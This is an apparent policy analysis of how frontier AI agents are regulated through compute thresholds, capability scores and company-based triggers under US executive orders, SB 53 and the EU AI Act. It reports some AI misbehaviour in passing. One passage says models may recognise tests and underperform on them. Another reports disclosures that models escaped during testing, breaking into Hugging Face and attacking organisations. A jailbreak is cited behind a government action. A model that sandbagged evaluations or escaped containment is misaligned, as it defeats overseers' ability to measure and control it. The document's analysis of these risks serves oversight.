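The longest-standing objection to a fixed compute threshold is that the capability it corresponds to changes every year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training computation about every nine months. At that rate, the gain would be 16-fold in the three years after Executive Order 14110, and a developer could use about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model that took 10^26 in 2023. Meanwhile, the largest companies keep increasing their computation. Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, and Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

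These trends call for opposite corrections. A government has to raise the threshold to keep a law focused on the few most advanced models, but lower it to cover every model with some fixed dangerous ability as that ability takes less compute to train. Transformer's article sets this dispute aside because its proposal deals only with the first appearance of dangerous abilities. A government that requires developers to declare agentic training can't avoid the choice. It should raise the threshold if it wants early notice of unprecedented agents, or lower it if it wants a register of all highly capable agents. SB 53 provides for an annual reassessment, which Maldonado considers weaker than the EU's arrangement. The EU starts from a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, and its Commission can change the threshold itself.

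Distillation is harder to address by adjusting the compute threshold. Maldonado lists it among several ways to derive a smaller model from a larger one, along with pruning, which removes parts of a network, and quantization, which stores its parameters less precisely. All of them can preserve much of the larger model's behaviour with a small fraction of the computation. A threshold low enough to include every such model would also include a huge number of ordinary ones. New York instead named distillation explicitly and covered distilled models only if the teacher was a frontier model. Some versions of SB 1047 covered any model with capabilities similar to those of a model at the compute threshold, which would have dealt with distillation without naming it. Transformer's article calls that clause "a bit of a fudge" but defends it. The clause brings back the problem of measuring capability,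 though only for models below the threshold.

Measures of training computation cannot account for the computation a model uses when it runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that might need 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered in one pass, but only 10^24 if it could make repeated attempts. Ansari notes that neither Executive Order 14110 nor the EU's AI Act addresses computation at use.

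Defenders of thresholds have replied that a law could count this computation too. Osogami's objection applies, since it is unclear where one session of an agent ends and the next begins. The amount also depends on the customer, so a developer could not report it before release. Ansari accepts a more modest defence, that a training threshold is still useful for picking out models for closer attention but cannot be the whole law. That seems right for a declaration duty, because even a model that improves greatly with more computation during use has usually had expensive training first. The threshold fails mainly when a small model can match the leading systems by using a lot of computation at that stage.

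Maldonado would replace the fixed number with a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to write the definition and update it regularly. This would follow the technology more closely, but a developer would still need to know its model's abilities before it knew whether it was covered. The definition would work best as the second stage of Heim and Koessler's scheme, with a simple compute threshold determining who must be tested.

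### Choosing the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the largest developers as companies, rather than use computation or capability as the main trigger for regulation. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. A covered company would be responsible for all its risky activities, including how it secures its secret algorithms and uses unreleased models.

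Some of their reasons concern the difficulty of counting. Models may soon continue to learn while people use them, and it is unclear whether all that use would count as training. A covered model might also design a much more efficient architecture, which the developer might use to train a new model that stays under the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the new model inherits the old one's status. States could answer these questions differently even if their statutes set the same threshold. Annual spending raises such questions too, but accountants and courts have long dealt with similar ones.

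A company might split its spending among subsidiaries so that none exceeded $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that an attempt would be obvious because very few firms could plausibly claim to be at the frontier. They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to firms well below the limit. If that happens, they say, regulating the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough.

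Under SB 53, a frontier developer counts as large if its annual gross revenue exceeds $500 million, and only large developers have the full set of duties. A company that reaches the compute threshold with less revenue has to publish a simpler transparency report. New York's amended Act uses the same revenue figure and adds up the revenue of affiliated companies, which makes it harder for a company to stay under the limit by splitting its business.

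Spending is a better guide to AI development than revenue. A start-up might raise $3 billion, spend half of it on training in a year and earn $50 million from customers. It would have only the lighter duties under SB 53, however advanced its agent was, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would cover it fully. Legislators may prefer revenue because it measures a company's ability to pay for compliance. But a short declaration costs little, so there is less reason to exempt a company with little revenue.

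A trigger based on the developer could make a declaration of agentic training much easier to draft. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company might have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability, whether it releases a new model, changes an old one or begins "some new form of training". The law wouldn't need to define where one model ends and another begins, but it would still have to describe what to disclose. A company could still describe a new training method as routine, but relabeling would no longer remove the company from the law, and the authority could ask further questions. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a combined rule for any developer that has trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP, which would keep the simple numerical threshold but apply the duties to everything the company does.

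### The secret benchmark of June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, contains no compute threshold. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to create "a classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) must determine, after consulting other officials, the score or other threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

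The scheme is voluntary. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

On paper, tested capability determines which models qualify. Relabeling the training would achieve nothing, because the developer's methods are irrelevant. The test is secret, so it is hard to train for or to fail by a chosen margin. But it covers only hacking and related skills, so an agent that could run a business for months without help but could not break into computers might never qualify.

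Officials also have wide discretion over how the test works. The order does not specify the tasks, the passing score or how often to revise them, and it gives developers no enforceable right to challenge a result. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and that the scheme could miss important models if the eventual criteria are narrow or major developers decline to take part. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* still argues that a government benchmark is a sturdier foundation than the 2023 order. That is true if the benchmark measures the danger well, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

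The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, still listed which models the framework covers as an open question. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the framework exempts American open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If so, capability is not the only criterion, and two models with identical scores could receive different treatment because of how their developers release them. The exemption is also odd on safety grounds, since a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release.

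### The June action against Anthropic

The government restricted two models before the framework existed. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model and warned about its hacking ability, though analysts dispute the extent of that ability. On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, a related model for general use, and Anthropic had to withdraw both. It restored them on 1 July.

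The NSA's threshold cannot easily explain this decision, since the order gave agencies until 1 August to set one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the action apparently followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. It found no formal testing process or agreed threshold behind the decision. If two models are equally good at hacking, the one with weaker safeguards is more dangerous to release, but neither a test of maximum ability nor a description of the training would show the difference.

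The legal basis was also uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog examines the theory that giving a foreigner access to controlled technology counts as an export even inside the United States. A model's future answers do not exist until someone asks for them, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that such potential access is not a release. The department could in principle have put the models themselves on its control list, but in 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for them.

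The government soon used the same discretion, in a milder form, with OpenAI. OpenAI began with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request, and the administration reportedly approved a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Conner at the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, whatever the order says. The article accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It mainly objects that a president can now decide in secret which models reach the public, without rules from Congress or a clear route to the courts.

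Officials did not use a capability-based trigger, so the action does not show whether one would work. It does show why publishing the trigger matters. Anthropic had no known score to stay below and no deadline to meet, and the government intervened only after customers had begun to rely on the models. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a regularly updated threshold, based on computation or capability, so that developers know in advance whether they face a review.

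## The EU AI Act: a compute presumption that capability evidence can rebut

The European Union's AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the usual American figure, and uses it differently. The legal test is what a model can do. Crossing the threshold only creates a rebuttable presumption that the model is among the most capable, which holds until the developer disproves it. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, but may argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also place models trained with less compute in this category. Training methods don't affect whether the Act applies, but developers must document them once it does.

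### A capability test with a compute shortcut

The Act places some duties on developers of all general-purpose AI models and heavier ones on developers of models "with systemic risk". Only the heavier duties include notification. They also require developers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity.

Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk, which brings heavier obligations, if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. A model is also classified this way if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

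A developer can't easily apply that definition to its own model. Article 51 calls for evaluation with technical tools and benchmarks, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) left the choice of tools to later legislation. The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

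The Commission expects the bar for "the most advanced models" to rise as models improve, while the compute threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it. As more developers cross that threshold, more of them will have a reasonable argument that their models are no longer among the most advanced. This suits a government that wants to watch only the leading agents, but an agent that can break into a company's network can still do so after a rival overtakes it.

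### Notice before the large run

Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission, counted from when the model passes the threshold or when the developer learns that it will. Developers usually learn this early because they reserve computing capacity in advance. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts. A developer whose estimate is below 10^25 FLOP has to keep checking the total as it develops the model further. If it plans to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP and decides after pre-training to add 2 × 10^24 FLOP of RL, the two weeks begin when it makes that decision rather than when the RL ends.

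A capability-based trigger cannot give this early notice, but the notification contains very little. Under the guidelines, the developer reports the estimated computation, to two significant figures, and explains how it worked out the estimate. It doesn't have to say whether it plans to train the model on long tasks or with tools, so the Commission learns that a large model is coming but not whether it will be an agent.

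Estimates are also allowed to be off by up to 30%, so a developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP could actually use 1.04 × 10^25 and cross the threshold without knowing it.

### What a low test score gains

A developer can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It would normally argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and it must provide the evidence. This should include benchmark results or, for a model still in training, forecasts of them. The European Commission strongly advises developers to add anything else that affects capability, including training techniques, expected tool use and the amount of text the model can handle at once. The Commission then assesses whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and considers how far the model exceeds the compute threshold. The presumption stands if the evidence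 is inconclusive.

A low score therefore helps a developer much less than it would under a purely capability-based trigger. In the earlier example, a developer tested its agent without letting it keep notes and avoided a declaration with a score of 44%. If that agent had taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the developer would already have had to notify the Commission, and the 44% would only be evidence in a request to be released from further duties. Officials could ask why the test ruled out notes when customers would obviously allow them. The duties would still apply while officials considered the request.

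A developer that rebuts the presumption must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if it learns that the decision rested on seriously incomplete or misleading information. An agent that avoided the heavier duties because its developer expected it to have few tools would presumably become subject to them if the developer later gave it many more. A developer also cannot rebut the presumption by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission treats these as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that the model lacks the underlying ability.

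A leading company also has commercial reasons not to attempt a rebuttal, since it would have to tell the Commission that its model was well behind its rivals while telling customers the opposite. Rebuttal makes more sense for a developer that used a lot of compute and got a mediocre model.

The procedure still depends on good measurement. A developer can make an honest forecast of agentic skill before training and be badly wrong. If a model recognises tests and underperforms on them, its developer may submit scores that are too low without realising it. Because the developer bears the burden of proof, such doubts count against it, but only if officials know enough to raise them.

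### Models below the threshold

Below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission has to show that a model poses systemic risk. A run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would create no presumption, however capable the resulting model. Article 52, read literally, requires notification from any developer whose model has high-impact capabilities, whatever its computation. But until further legislation adds other tests, the Commission's guidelines limit the duty to models above the threshold and certain modified versions of systemic-risk models. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. In practice, a developer below the threshold can wait for the Commission to act and has no reason to look for capabilities that might attract the Commission's attention.

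The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data, computation and number of users, as well as its benchmark results, its level of autonomy and the tools it can use. Autonomy and tool access are the closest the Act comes to a trigger for agents. The annex doesn't say how much autonomy is enough, which gives officials useful discretion but would not work as a test that developers apply to themselves. A developer whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

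The panel's alerts have been slow to become available. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that, in July 2025, the Commission intended to rely on them during the year before its enforcement powers began. The Commission announced the panel's 60 members only in June 2026, two months before that year ended (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

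Article 52, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have published a list or announced any designation or decision on a rebuttal. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether developers have tried to rebut the presumption and failed, or have not tried.

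### Method as something to document

The Act mentions reinforcement learning (RL) only in passing. Recital 97, part of the explanatory text before the articles, says that developers typically train general-purpose models "through various methods, such as self-supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning". The legal definition in Article 3(63) gives self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its training data, only as an example. A company could switch from RL to supervised training, or rename one as the other, without changing whether the Act applies.

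Technique matters once the Act covers a model. Annex XI requires developers to document, among other things, the training methods and techniques, the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise. That last requirement comes close to a disclosure of purpose, and wording based on purpose best fits the published recipes for agents. A developer that trained a model to complete long tasks with tools would have to record that fact, whatever it called the algorithm. Relabeling the training would make the documentation inaccurate rather than let the developer avoid the law.

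Developers must keep this documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and hand it over on request. This requirement is weaker than a duty to declare, because officials have to know enough to ask. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to keep the documentation unless the model has systemic risk, so there may be no official record of how cheap open agents were trained.

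The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice partly fills this gap for the largest developers, who can sign it voluntarily to show compliance with the Act. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that most leading Western developers have signed, but Meta has not. Before releasing a systemic-risk model, signatories send the AI Office a safety report that includes a description of how they trained the model. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way, and the European Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information, including about changes to their models.

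Developers therefore tell the Commission about the amount of computation before training and about the method shortly before release, often months later. RL on long tasks usually takes place between those dates. The AI Office encourages developers to stay in informal contact during training, but a developer that adds a month of such RL to a model it has already notified the Commission about does not have to send a new notification.

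### Which models and which computation count

The Act's systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's working criterion, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers and officials can depart from this criterion in exceptional cases. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it exceeds the compute threshold, and a model below the threshold may be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

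One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to play chess or video games. Its training compute is ten times the threshold, but the rules don't cover it because it can't generate language, images or video in the required ways and can do only narrow tasks. The EU's approach therefore avoids the false alarm over game-playing programs that Schuett expected from a rule naming RL. However, a model that controlled many kinds of robot but produced no language would also fail the working criterion, and the Commission would have to make an exception to cover it.

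The treatment of code changed during drafting. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, from April 2025, gave a model trained only on computer code as an example of one that might be exempt, because coding is a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines omit that example and state that text includes code. A company whose agent only writes software can therefore no longer cite the example to argue for exemption, though it could still claim that its model is too narrow.

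For the 10^25 threshold, developers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities before release. The final guidelines do not name RL, but they cover it because they include any computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. The consultation draft had listed RL from human feedback.

| Computation | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, supervised training and RL of the model itself | Yes |
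| Generating private training data, including examples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into the final one | Yes |
| Training a teacher model used for distillation | No |
| Training a separate reward model | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |

Under the rule on discarded data, a developer that generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100. A company that lets its model attempt thousands of long tasks and then trains on the successful attempts therefore cannot reduce the computation it must count by calling this supervised training. By the same reasoning, attempts generated during ordinary RL should probably count too, although the guidelines don't address them directly.

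To estimate the total from hardware, a developer multiplies the number of chips, N, by the time in seconds, L, the chip's peak speed, H, and the share of that speed it actually achieved, U:

C = N × L × H × U

For example, 10,000 H100 chips running for four weeks at 15% of their peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second perform about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than a third of the EU threshold, from an RL stage about as long as Beam's. Epoch AI assumes a range of 5% to 20% for RL, which would put the total between 1.2 × 10^24 and 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so a developer needs good records of utilisation to know how close it is to the threshold.

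The different treatment of merging and distillation is hard to justify for agents, because both methods could produce equally good agents from the same amount of RL. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, then makes five specialist copies and gives each 10^24 FLOP of RL. If it merges the specialists' parameters, as the K2-Horizon team did, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer must notify the Commission. If it instead distils them into one model, as DeepSeek did with V4, the specialists' RL isn't counted, and the total is only 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, including 5 × 10^23 for the distillation.

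Two practical reasons support the exclusion. A developer that learns from another company's model usually doesn't know how much computation went into it, and counting a large teacher's whole training could push a tiny student over the threshold. These reasons are much weaker when the developer trained the teachers itself. The Commission could require developers to count the computation used to train their own teachers and continue to exclude everyone else's.

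### The one-third rule for modified models

When a developer keeps training its own model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model, and the developer's existing duties continue. Another company that modifies the model takes on its own duties only if the change is significant. The working criterion for a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

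A company that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not. If the original has systemic risk and the modification exceeds the one-third mark, the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission.

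The Commission expected few modifications to be this large, and most agentic training by outside companies would not come close. AgentFounder's extra stage took roughly a seventh of the lower fallback figure, and LIMI's training took far less. But a large RL project could qualify. Beam's RL used an estimated 85% as much computation as its pre-training, based on the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for chip utilisation, so it would have qualified if a different company had carried it out. At the least favourable end of those ranges, the figure is about 25%, which is too low to qualify.

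The final rule also leaves a gap that the AI Office's consultation draft would have closed by adding the original and later training compute together. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of RL on long tasks. The total, 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the threshold, but the added training is only 31% of the original, so the company probably doesn't become the provider of the new model. The original developer never crossed the threshold, so neither would notify the Commission. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that the RL had changed the model significantly, but it would have to learn about the RL some other way.

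### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, require changes, order a model's withdrawal from the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces a further regulation that sets out how developers must give officials and independent experts access to their models. When a developer cites low scores to rebut the presumption, officials can now test the model themselves instead of relying on those scores.

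The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their heavier duties. The office has limited capacity for this work. Fewer than a third of its staff work on AI safety, as reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

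In an open letter, several European organisations complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computation and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Even compute is easy for outsiders to check only if they have the staff and access. A false figure just below 10^25 would be more valuable to a developer than a false benchmark score submitted afterwards, because it would keep the developer out of the notification system altogether.

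The 10^25 threshold seems not to have changed. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists its main effects, such as later deadlines for high-risk systems, and doesn't mention the threshold. The Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and its researchers have studied whether a capability score could replace it.

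### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The first serious dispute over these rules concerns agents that escaped during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Uuk notes that in November the Commission asked for more detail, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

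Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act extends that far. Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and both incidents happened during testing. On this reading, a company has no duties to the Commission over what an unreleased model does in its laboratory.

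The Commission has good arguments in reply. Recital 97 limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of such activities, and preserves the developer's duties if it later releases the model. A separate exemption in Article 2(6), quoted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers only models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A company that tests a model before selling it has another purpose. Developers must also notify the Commission before training is complete, when no model can yet be on the market, which supports a wider reading. The Commission therefore treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run and expects developers to manage its risks from then on.

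This case is strongest for a model the company has released or intends to release. Even then, a court could hold that the duty to notify begins early while the duty to manage risks begins at release. The case is weaker for a model the company never plans to sell. Recital 97 says that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties, but a recital can only help interpret the articles, not override them.

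The question is pressing for agents because a developer can get great value from one without releasing it, for example by having it write code or run experiments. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product it sells. A coding agent that builds such a product might qualify, but one that only does exploratory research might not. California's definition avoids this problem by covering anyone who has started training a large enough model. A declaration duty for agentic training should do the same, since otherwise a developer could keep its most capable agents off the register by using them only in-house.

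## European studies on replacing compute with a capability score

The EU AI Act's legal test is capability, but in practice the Commission relies on training compute because nobody has settled how to measure capability. Recital 111 calls for a methodology for classifying models with systemic risk. To help develop one, the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, assembled 15 outside experts, who worked from September 2024 to June 2025. In October 2025 it published six of their studies, four of which could help lawmakers write a capability-based trigger. The studies are expert advice and do not bind the Commission.

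A useful test case for all four is a chatbot whose developer trains it, some months after release, to complete long tasks with tools. LIMI showed that such training can improve a model's results on long agent tasks far more than on other benchmarks.

### One score from several tests

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines a model's results on several existing benchmarks into one score. Under this proposal, a model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as well as a chosen reference model.

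Hobbhahn and colleagues weight the benchmarks using principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method. They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and put the columns on a common scale so that a test does not dominate merely because its scores are more spread out. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, so the columns contain much of the same information. PCA finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models, which preserves as much of the difference between them as a single number can. The researchers interpret this number as general capability.

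The demonstration used 33 models and four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and GPQA-diamond contains very hard science questions. MATH level 5 contains the hardest problems from a mathematics collection, and HumanEval requires models to write short computer programs. Each result is a fraction between 0 and 1.

To get a model's score, Hobbhahn and colleagues multiplied its GPQA-diamond result by 3.27, its MMLU-Pro result by 2.60, its MATH result by 2.30 and its HumanEval result by 1.98. They then added the four products and subtracted 5.25.

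The reference model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 0.99. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o itself, reached that line.

This score captured 69% of the variation in the table. The rest includes whatever distinguishes models of similar general ability. PCA also gives little weight to a test whose results don't follow the others, even if the skill it measures is important. It would therefore tend to discount agentic skill if that turned out to be partly independent of skill at exam questions. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simpler version that avoids this problem by letting the authority weight each test by its importance. In their example this would have changed little, because PCA gave the four standardised tests almost equal weight.

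Developers cannot evade such a score by relabeling their training, but it cannot fully replace the compute threshold for early notice. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves note that predicting capabilities from scale remains difficult.

### How much five points matter

Suppose an authority uses the simpler version with the invented weights and percentage scores below.

| Test | Weight | Reference model | New model | New model with a science shortfall |
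|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.30 | 78 | 80 | 80 |
| Science | 0.30 | 60 | 60 | 55 |
| Mathematics | 0.20 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Coding | 0.20 | 88 | 90 | 90 |
| **Weighted total** | | **73.0** | **74.0** | **72.5** |

The new model scores one point above the reference model. Scoring five points lower in science would lower its overall score by 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 points, leaving it half a point below the reference model and outside the duty. The same shortfall in mathematics would reduce its score by one point, leaving the two models level, so the duty would still apply. A single five-point shortfall can change the result only for models within 1.5 points of the reference score, but the status of those models is the most likely to be disputed.

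The demonstration includes a real model in this position. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.11, above the threshold of 0.99. A drop of about 3.5 percentage points on GPQA-diamond, or seven more wrong answers out of 198 questions, would have put it below the threshold.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how stable their ranking was by adding random noise to the results and removing benchmarks. When they removed one benchmark at a time, the new ranking agreed with the old one at a Kendall's tau between 0.91 and 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. They conclude the method is robust enough for practical use. That is reasonable for a ranking, but a legal threshold needs more stability. With 33 models there are 528 possible pairs, and a tau of 0.91 means about 23 of them switched order. If one of those pairs includes the reference model, a developer's legal duties change.

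The testing itself caused a much larger error. DeepSeek-R1 finished 31st of the 33 models, although DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model, came fifth. R1 kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out the fault and present the table only as an illustration, but the result shows how badly a test run in good faith can underrate a model that reasons at length.

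The fault could matter even more under their proposal for saving money, which is to stop testing a model if it scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, or later if it falls short on GPQA-diamond or MATH level 5. The cut-offs are illustrative. R1's faulty MMLU-Pro result was 49.9%, so an authority following these steps would have dismissed it after one test. A model with good agentic skills but mediocre general knowledge could also be dismissed before anyone had given it an agent task.

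### Who chooses the reference model and the tests

The enforcement authority would choose the reference model on legal, policy and risk grounds. This choice matters far more than the exact weights. If the authority had replaced GPT-4o with o1-preview, another OpenAI model in the table, two models would have reached the threshold instead of nine. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as their example in February 2025, but by July they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic. Developers would benefit from a high reference point, so the authority would need to publish its reasons for the choice.

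A group of experts from several disciplines could recommend benchmarks, but the body responsible for the list would make the final decision. The tests should be widely accepted, cover a broad range of skills and be public if developers are to run them themselves. They should also require little money and time, with a suggested guide of $1,000 and three days of one skilled person's work. Because public test questions can leak into training data, the authority could keep some questions hidden to check whether a model's public score is too high or suspiciously low.

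A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. Hobbhahn and colleagues would consider a benchmark saturated, and replace it, once the top three models all score within one percentage point of the maximum. They would review the benchmarks, the threshold and the instructions every six months. Each replacement would require running the models in the table on the new benchmark, recalculating the weights and giving the reference model a new score. The authority would therefore need continued access to the reference model.

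The one-point rule is probably too strict. In the demonstration, the three best models scored between 93.9% and 97.0% on HumanEval, so the benchmark was not saturated under the rule, yet Hobbhahn and colleagues thought it might already have stopped distinguishing leading models. Benchmarks often contain questions with wrong official answers, which can keep even a perfect model below 100%. The researchers would let the regulator lower the official maximum in such cases.

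To discourage deliberate underperformance, the proposal would forbid training on the test questions and specify exactly how to run each test. If the authority got a substantially better result using the method the developer claimed to have used, the authority's result would count. The proposal also relies on companies wanting to look good on famous benchmarks, an incentive that is weaker for a model used only inside the company.

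### Whether the tests measure agency

The four tests in the demonstration do not measure agency. A model can answer a chemistry question or write a short function without choosing tools, recovering from a failed attempt or keeping track of a plan. The skills the tests do measure help an agent, but a model can have them and still be poor at completing tasks.

Hobbhahn and colleagues recognise this gap. Their full list adds SWE-bench Verified, a software test, and MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, but they left both out of the formula. For these tests, they would give every model a command line, a way to run Python and a tool for editing files. They want to compare models rather than find each one's limit, so they don't ask for the best possible scaffolding. This works for a ranking if the scaffolding suits all the models about equally well, but a model trained with its own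 special tools might do much worse with the standard ones.

To control costs, they suggest using 50 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems. If a model solves about half of the problems, the standard error on a sample of 50 is about seven percentage points, so a five-point difference could easily be due to chance. Longer agent tasks cost more to run, which would push the authority towards even smaller samples.

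The two additional tests also cover only software and machine learning. A trigger for agents would need tasks from other kinds of work, such as web research or running an office process, and some would have to be much longer. It would also need to give the agent tests enough weight. If the basket contained six equally weighted tests and the chatbot gained 28 points on one of them after agentic training, its average would rise by less than five points. That might move a model near the threshold above it, but a weaker model could become a very good agent and stay below. For a declaration duty, a separate threshold for the agent tests would be better than an average in which poor exam results can cancel out strong agentic ones.

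The Commission does not appear to have adopted the score since its publication. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (August 2026) still says high-impact capabilities are presumed above 10^25 FLOP. In November, Martino Lena complained in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that providers' own criteria still partly determine what counts as "frontier". An official score would reduce dependence on providers' criteria, provided the authority could run the tests itself.

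### A scale for generality that leaves out planning

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, examine whether a model is general-purpose, which decides whether this part of the Act applies to it. They select four of 14 cognitive abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They leave out "planning and sequential decision-making and acting", the ability closest to agency, but accept that other selections would be defensible. They also argue that testing whether models complete set tasks covers the ability to act, but this is convincing only if the tasks require action over many steps.

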